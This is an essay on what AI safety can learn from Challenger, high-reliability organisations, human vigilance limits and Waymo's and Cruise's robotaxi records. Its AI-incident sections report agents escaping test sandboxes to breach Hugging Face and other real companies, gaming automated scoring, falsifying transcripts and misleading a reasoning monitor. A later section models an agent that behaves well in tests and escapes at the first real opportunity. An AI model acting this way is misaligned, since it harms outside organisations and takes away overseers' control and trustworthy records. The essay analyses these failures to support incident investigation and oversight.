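Each of the Space Shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of several sections, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but engineers found one eroded after the second flight, in 1981. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. In 1982 NASA decided that it could not count on the second ring, but it waived its own requirement for a backup. It kept flying the Shuttle, and more damage followed.

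On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the launch of *Challenger*, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. They had found the worst leakage after that launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The next day, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

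The engineers had shown NASA only the flights with damage, and one of those was in warm weather, so the link with cold looked weak. The commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, using data that Thiokol and NASA already had before the launch. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above, but on all four flights at 17°C or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was less than half a per cent.

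In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and she disagreed with the many people who had concluded that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time engineers and managers found damage, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and recorded the decision, and the next team used that decision as its starting point. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Some of the engineers who objected to the 1986 launch had themselves approved earlier flights with damaged rings.

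Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the evening before it. Thiokol's engineers recognised the danger in time, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, an important customer. NASA in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas safety reviews normally require them to show that it is safe.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post, describes the same pattern at AI companies. In its example, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing Opus 4.6, acknowledged the risk, and released the model. The post argues that each release without a catastrophe makes the next shortcut easier to accept. The warning is reasonable, but one documented shortcut does not establish a drift. Better evidence would be a series of decisions in which a company accepted steadily larger departures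 from its own rules.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are *complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow doubted that an organisation could both let people on the spot improvise, which complexity requires, and keep strict central control, which tight coupling requires. Adding safeguards also makes the system more complex.

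Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. When one sailor reported losing a tool on deck, airborne planes had to divert to land, and the sailor received a commendation the next day. In routine work people follow the chain of command, but in an emergency they defer to whoever knows most about the problem.

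Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and sided mostly with Perrow. The lack of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan uncovered many close calls, some caused by the safeguards themselves.

The theories are hard to test because supporters of either can explain almost any record. The Berkeley group's supporters can say after an accident that the organisation was never highly reliable, and Perrow's can say after a long safe period that the accident has not happened yet. In a fair test, researchers would rate each system's complexity and coupling, and each operator's practices, before looking at the accident figures. Accident rates should depend mainly on the technology if Perrow is right. If the Berkeley group is right, rates should vary widely among organisations that use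 the same technology, and their practices should predict which have the lowest rates.

Airlines offer a rough version of this test because they fly similar aircraft everywhere. In Barnett's figures, the risk of death in the most dangerous group of countries is more than 30 times that in the safest. This suggests that organisation matters a great deal, although airports and regulators differ too. In Perrow's favour, Frederick Wolf found that more complex American oil refineries had more accidental chemical releases, but they also have more equipment that can leak. Perrow therefore seems too pessimistic about how far people can reduce the accident rate, though nobody has shown that they can reduce it to zero.

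### The limits of human supervisors

Many designs rely on a person to notice when a machine goes wrong, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for hidden objects. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Supervising an automated system therefore gets harder as the system improves, because its mistakes become rarer.

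People also trust machines too much. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When it missed one, they responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the computer.

Too many alarms can be as bad as none. In the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms. Engineering guidance suggests that an operator can comfortably handle about one every ten minutes.

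AI monitoring can produce the same overload. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent actions a day, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nearly all the dangerous actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, reviewers will receive about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right about 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about faulty practice tasks as false alarms, so some of the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

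### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous activity and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

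Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. By then, it had missed or misjudged several warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
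|---|---|---|
| May | Agents that should have been isolated leave one another messages in a shared software service, and some reach the internet | An internal team sees some of this, but the activity continues |
| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious network activity | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service crashes, and staff find that agents have taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
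| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not detect the escape until after 19 July |

As in the O-ring record, staff dealt with each problem and then carried on. But this sequence lasted weeks rather than years, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were. The failure was therefore more about not passing information to people who could have understood it than about gradually accepting a known danger.

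OpenAI had no barrier that would hold if the shared service failed, and it did not routinely monitor agents' written reasoning in its research tests. Faulty tasks added to the danger because agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

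After the incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could access the internet, and examined each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. It added a second, independent layer of network isolation and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

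This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as Thiokol's engineers needed. It will last only if false alarms are rare, because staff who must repeatedly stop valuable work will be tempted to explain alerts away. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal agent monitoring still had gaps.

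### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

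In one case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into a company's systems but stopped when it identified them as real. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

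Anthropic had relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had properly checked that the environment was sealed, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. Either precaution could have revealed the problem early.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

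Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had mainly blamed operational mistakes, because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated. Researchers then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were too willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the run in which the research model had stopped, it usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

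The revised explanation changes the remedy, because a reckless model needs different training as well as the better checks that an operational mistake calls for. Anthropic made both changes. It now blocks suspected escapes before they happen and asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable. It also added tests for the behaviour it had found. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

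One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A biased argument could therefore be a common cause of failure, defeating both the model's training and the monitor. The monitors that block actions during a run, however, reliably caught the behaviour.

### Who investigates AI incidents

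Both companies brought in METR, but on terms that an air accident investigator would not accept. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR took no payment but used free computing credits that it valued at about $400,000. METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of its drafting decisions.

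The investigation was still useful. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not remove the main reason for the attack.

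METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators of AI incidents need records that agents cannot alter, just as an aircraft's crew cannot alter the data in its flight recorder.

Anthropic offered broader terms in its agreement with METR, which runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees have. This is closer to what an accident board needs, but Anthropic could have refused to grant it.

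METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Nobody knows how complete that count is, because AI has no incident reporting system like aviation's.

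### What the law makes companies report

Aviation's reporting duties cover more than deaths. American operators must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. The new AI laws concentrate on severe harm:

| Rules | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Immediately | Operators must report listed serious incidents, and staff can report others confidentially |
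| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Mostly outside the duty |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No confidential system like aviation's |
| European Union, AI Act | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mostly outside the duty |

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was injured in the July incidents, but OpenAI's agents falsified records, and their test measured hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could therefore argue either way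 about whether the duty applied.

The European code sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to fit the Hugging Face intrusion better. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act applies to an unreleased model.

In May and June, OpenAI had warnings but no breach of another company to report, so shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped. A confidential channel might have, because an engineer who saw agents exchanging messages could have reported it without deciding whether it counted as a critical incident. California and New York could add such a channel without waiting for a death. As in aviation, the people who receive the reports would need to be separate from those who impose fines.

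A proposed federal law would leave the same gap. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face breach as one reason for it. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty would apply only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face.

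## Driverless cars as a test of the methods

Driverless taxis run on trained software and carry the public every day, and their operators must report crashes to the US government. They are therefore the best available test of whether safety engineering works for trained systems. Waymo, which has the longest record, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and now operates in 15 American cities.

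### Where a car may drive

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work properly. For a car, these include the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), a filing with a Californian regulator, sets out the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The domain covers large parts of California, every type of road including freeways, all speed limits, day and night, and rain and fog. The cars may not drive themselves when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

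Testers use a defined domain to choose which conditions to sample, but the car must also detect when it is about to leave that domain. It should then reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually by pulling over and stopping. Waymo can narrow the domain at any time, for example by keeping cars off certain roads in bad weather.

Drawing a domain on a map is easier than describing everything inside it. For example, "freeways" includes freeways where workers have closed some lanes for the night, a situation that Waymo's cars repeatedly handled incorrectly in 2026.

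### Rules for hazards with nothing broken

The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and covers malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could avoid it. A higher rating requires more rigorous development.

A driverless car can also kill someone when nothing has malfunctioned. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her and never predicted her path correctly. The person supervising the car was not watching the road.

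*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, drops this assumption. Engineers using it look for hazards from the limits of sensors and software, gaps in the specification, and foreseeable misuse. They redesign the car to handle the dangerous scenarios they know about, and use simulation and road tests to search for others. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) points out that developers must also argue that the risk from scenarios they have not found is acceptable, which is much harder.

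Two newer standards fill other gaps. UL 4600, from 2020, calls for a safety case for autonomous products and lists what the case should address. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the AI components, including whether their training data represent the conditions the car will meet.

Developers still have to decide how safe is safe enough. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 offers several possible justifications, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) or showing that the car reduces risk overall. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN and EU regulations it examined both use human driving as the baseline.

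### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo decides whether each new version of its software is ready. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists three basic types of testing: simulation, closed courses and public roads. Engineers can use simulation to replay a near miss and work out whether it would have become a crash. On a closed course, they can stage situations too dangerous to try in traffic.

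*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies to the results. For one criterion, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start and compare the software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. For another, they predict crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compare the predictions with human rates. Other criteria cover traffic law, cybersecurity, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and stops in places where a car should keep moving. Waymo also tracks how quickly its staff discover new situations that could cause severe injuries, because if they keep finding them, many more probably remain.

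The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, who make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board also decides how to introduce the release. It can start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage and divide the miles among cities. Suppose a release has an unnoticed fault that causes one serious crash per million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would have, on average, two such crashes in the first week. With a cap of 100,000 miles, the chance of even one before the board reviewed the results would be about 10 per cent.

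A separate team writes the safety case and looks for weaknesses in the whole process. After release, staff monitor the cars and can suspend the service. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the crash data as a check on the company's predictions.

This process uses most of the methods from the earlier sections, but outsiders cannot tell how strictly Waymo applies them. Everyone who approves a release works for the company, and Favarò and colleagues describe the criteria but not the targets. The leaders also combine the twelve results by judgement, and no fixed rule blocks a release that fails a particular criterion. The public therefore has to rely heavily on the crash record.

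### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the ranges account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts.

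| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it has the police report, so the total of three serious crashes could rise.

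Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties. They included only passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, which the comparison does not cover, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because dense districts have more crashes. The resulting human rate is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

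They also had to count vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Dividing crashes by total mileage would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

Finally, people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo raised the human rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. The intervals in the table do not account for error in this assumption, but such an error cannot explain the result, because Waymo would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes without the correction.

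### Who has checked the figures

Peer-reviewed journals have published Waymo's methods, and anyone can download the data. The most useful outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. Its researchers read the crash reports that several companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

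The results varied between cities. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS also depended on Waymo's mileage figures. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

One objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re therefore compared Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with those for recent car models. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims, though a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

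A more serious gap in the comparison is freeway driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not operate driverless cars during the IIHS study. Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways too. The figures also combine every software release, so a good average does not show that the newest version is safe. Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they operate.

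### What the miles show about deaths

American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even 271.3 million miles with no deaths would only rule out rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the national average.

By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, though in both cases another vehicle had run into the Waymo. Two fatal crashes in this distance would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.1 and 2.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a useful comparison, and counts deaths together with serious injuries.

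Some indirect evidence suggests that Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The large fall in serious injuries also makes a fall in deaths likely. But software may have rare faults unlike human mistakes, so the usual ratio of deaths to injuries may not apply.

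### Faults shared by the whole fleet

In autumn 2025, the Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped school bus. At least five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. That December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars by updating their software again, but the district reported further violations afterwards.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and cars stood still at junctions until Waymo suspended the service. This was a common-cause failure because the same power cut that made the cars need help also overloaded the workers who provide it.

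The freeway problem lasted longer. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that all the recalled cars had the fault. On 5 November three cars entered another active closure, on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

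The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway driving everywhere. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt in California that year. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice at the end of the month, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

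The faults involving school buses and freeway closures were systematic, so every car running the same software shared them. Waymo can in principle correct the whole fleet with one update, but its first updates for these faults did not fully work. It needed stronger evidence that a fix would work before relying on it.

The injury figures were of little use in predicting any of this. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions in the November construction closure. The crash comparison also excludes freeways. The DMV nevertheless treated the repeated incursions as evidence of danger, much as aviation authorities treat near misses.

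### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

The software pulled the car over as a safety response, but it had the wrong information about the car's situation. In STPA terms, pulling over was a command that is safe in most situations but was dangerous in this one. Stopping as a safety response therefore needs its own hazard analysis.

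Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. They tried to play the full video, but connection problems interfered, and nobody told the officials what they might have missed. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 cars. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

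Cruise might have survived the crash if it had been open about what happened. Regulators depend on companies for most of their information, so once they stop trusting a company's account of a crash, they have little reason to trust its safety case.

### What a general-purpose AI agent lacks

Driving is a difficult but bounded task. The car has to reach a destination without hitting anything or breaking the law, and engineers can list most of what it will encounter. McDermid and colleagues argue that nobody can properly assess a system's risk without knowing how people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home, where it may touch frail people, than in a factory, where the main danger is to maintenance staff. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly test what a model can do, because they don't know all the ways people will use it. A company can restrict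 an agent to one job, as the water plant's owners did, but the agent then loses much of its usefulness.

A car can also usually stop. The power cut and the Cruise crash show that stopping can do harm, but a stationary car is normally safer than one that keeps driving when its software can't interpret its surroundings. A general-purpose agent often has no equally safe state to fall back on.

Cars have frequent small failures that engineers can learn from. Waymo's 183 injury crashes provide far more information than its three serious ones, and the two kinds often have similar causes. General-purpose agents also make many small mistakes, but these may have little to do with the catastrophes that people fear most. An engineer could not use a thousand spreadsheet errors to estimate how likely an agent is to break out of a test environment. AI companies also rarely publish how many tasks their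 agents attempt, so outsiders can count some of the failures but cannot calculate a rate. IIHS had the same problem with Waymo's competitors.

The human baseline is the hardest condition to reproduce. IIHS could compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving on familiar roads. Researchers can measure how often human programmers or bookkeepers make mistakes and hold an agent doing the same work to that standard. But no human record is comparable to thousands of copies of one agent working together at machine speed, so developers would have to justify an acceptable rate of harm in some other way.

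Staged deployment is easier to copy. An AI company could cap the number of tasks that a new agent performs, as Waymo caps miles, and raise the cap only after reviewing the results. This would limit the damage from faults that show up early and do harm in proportion to use, but not the damage from a single catastrophic action.

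## How safety engineering differs from theoretical risk research

Engineers can test a driverless car because it exists. But many of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers would involve systems that nobody has built, and theoretical risk research deals with those cases.

| | Safety engineering | Theoretical risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this system safe enough to use here? | Which catastrophes are possible, and what would prevent them in principle? |
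| Object | One system, its operators and its surroundings | A whole class of systems, often future ones |
| Evidence | Tests, inspections and failure records | Mathematical models, thought experiments, history and experiments on simpler systems |
| Product | A changed design, a safety case, operating rules | A concept, a proof, an argument, a new hazard |
| Feedback | Incidents and near misses | Mostly criticism from other researchers |

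Safety engineering and theoretical risk research overlap. For example, when researchers train a small model to deceive its testers and check whether a monitor detects the deception, they are testing a real system to learn about future ones.

### A month's work on one risk

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its software, and asks a safety engineer and a theorist to spend a month on this risk.

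The engineer maps who can command what and finds that the shutdown command passes through a server whose software the agent maintains, so a bad edit, deliberate or not, could disable the command. The engineer moves the shutdown mechanism to a machine the agent cannot reach and runs 300 drills. All of them work, so by the rule of three the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. The company ends the month with a safer design, a test log and a list of remaining problems. One is that nobody on duty on Sunday nights has the authority to stop the agent.

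The theorist asks when an agent with aims of its own would behave well in tests and badly afterwards. In a simple model, the agent gains *G* if it takes a real opportunity to escape control, and loses *L* if the opportunity turns out to be a test. If it thinks the opportunity is real with probability *p*, it will try to escape when:

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose an agent would gain nine times as much by escaping in real use as it would lose by being caught in a test. It then tries to escape whenever it puts the chance that it is in real use above 10 per cent. If the tests look slightly artificial, its estimate might never exceed 5 per cent in a test but reach 50 per cent in real use. The agent then passes every test and tries to escape at the first real opportunity. The theorist writes a few pages recommending that tests be made harder to distinguish from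 real use and that limits be placed on what an agent could gain by escaping.

No one would have found the badly placed shutdown command by studying the inequality, and the drills provide no evidence about whether the agent would try to avoid shutdown. The theorist also assumes that the agent has stable aims and weighs gains against losses consistently, and the month's work tests neither assumption.

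### Soares's Moon rocket

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, drew a similar distinction in 2015. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* imagines a civilisation that learned to fly before it had calculus or understood the motion of planets, and now wants to land people on the Moon. The essay describes three kinds of work:

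- Safety engineering keeps the crew alive, with strong materials, an escape system and life support.
- Target selection decides where on the Moon to land. For AI, this means deciding what a powerful system should be used for, which is largely a moral question.
- Alignment theory works out how to steer there. For AI, this means finding out how, in principle, to direct a powerful system towards a specific goal.

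Soares adds strategy research, such as working out how to keep a space race from starting a war. Alignment theory and much strategy research are forms of theoretical risk research.

A crew cannot reach the Moon by pointing the rocket at it, because the Moon moves and gravity bends the rocket's path. In Soares's example, theorists therefore begin with a simpler question: how fast, and at what angle, would someone have to fire a cannonball to put it into orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere? People who cannot answer this are not ready to plan a Moon landing, though an engineer struggling to get a rocket off the ground may find the question silly because nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons.

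One of the theoretical questions studied by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was how to reason under *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about mathematical statements that one has not had time to prove. Standard theories of rational choice assume an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. MIRI also proposed a benchmark that asks whether anyone could write a program that reliably makes as much diamond as possible, given an extremely powerful computer, an automated factory and plenty of money. If no one could, more computing power will not solve the problem of directing an AI system.

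The rocketry analogy explains well why useful theory can look irrelevant, but it can't be used to tell which theory is useful. Soares concedes that early rocket theorists might have wasted their time on the aether, a substance that turned out not to exist. Critics have compared such early work to tenth-century scholars using what they knew about fire arrows to try to make a Moon rocket safe.

Developers have since built very capable models without a theory of logical uncertainty. This does not refute Soares, because the civilisation he imagines also reaches space by trial and error and only then discovers that it cannot steer. But steering may also be learnable by trial and error.

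### The case for engineering first

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI were making a very foolish mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other fields. The next year, Achiam called for a proper specification, with hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects no single brilliant idea to make AI safe. As in computer security, people will need many layers of protection, and they must start building them early because good practice spreads slowly. For example, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak expects future AI systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so lessons from today's models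 should carry over. Methods that show no sign of working on today's models will probably fail later.

Barak wants AI systems to comply with detailed specifications and to fill any gaps in ways an ordinary person would find reasonable, rather than act on their own theories of what is good for humanity. People already control companies and complex software this way without fully understanding them. But Barak does not think this will be easy, because aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate about a hundredfold, and AI developers have much less time and no single measure of success comparable to a safe landing.

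*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is Byrnes's reply to Achiam. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They understood each device well enough to predict its measurements, and they compared the predictions with many tests to find anything they had missed.

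Nobody could write such a specification for an AI system that founds and runs a company for years, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. In 1994, nobody could have told Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, how to run a cloud computing business. A list of forbidden actions does not solve this problem either, according to Byrnes. A system that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, and if a system reliably obeyed its spirit, the only rule it would need is "Don't do bad things."

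Byrnes underrates lists of what people want, because a system that is trying to comply still needs that information, just as an honest company benefits from detailed laws. But a list cannot make a system try to comply, and Barak agrees that nobody yet knows how to make compliance robust. Byrnes also regards the usual engineering practices as the minimum for getting a new system to work the first time.

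### Failures that allow no second try

Engineers can learn from a failure only if someone survives to try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks this is the main reason ordinary engineering will not be enough for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

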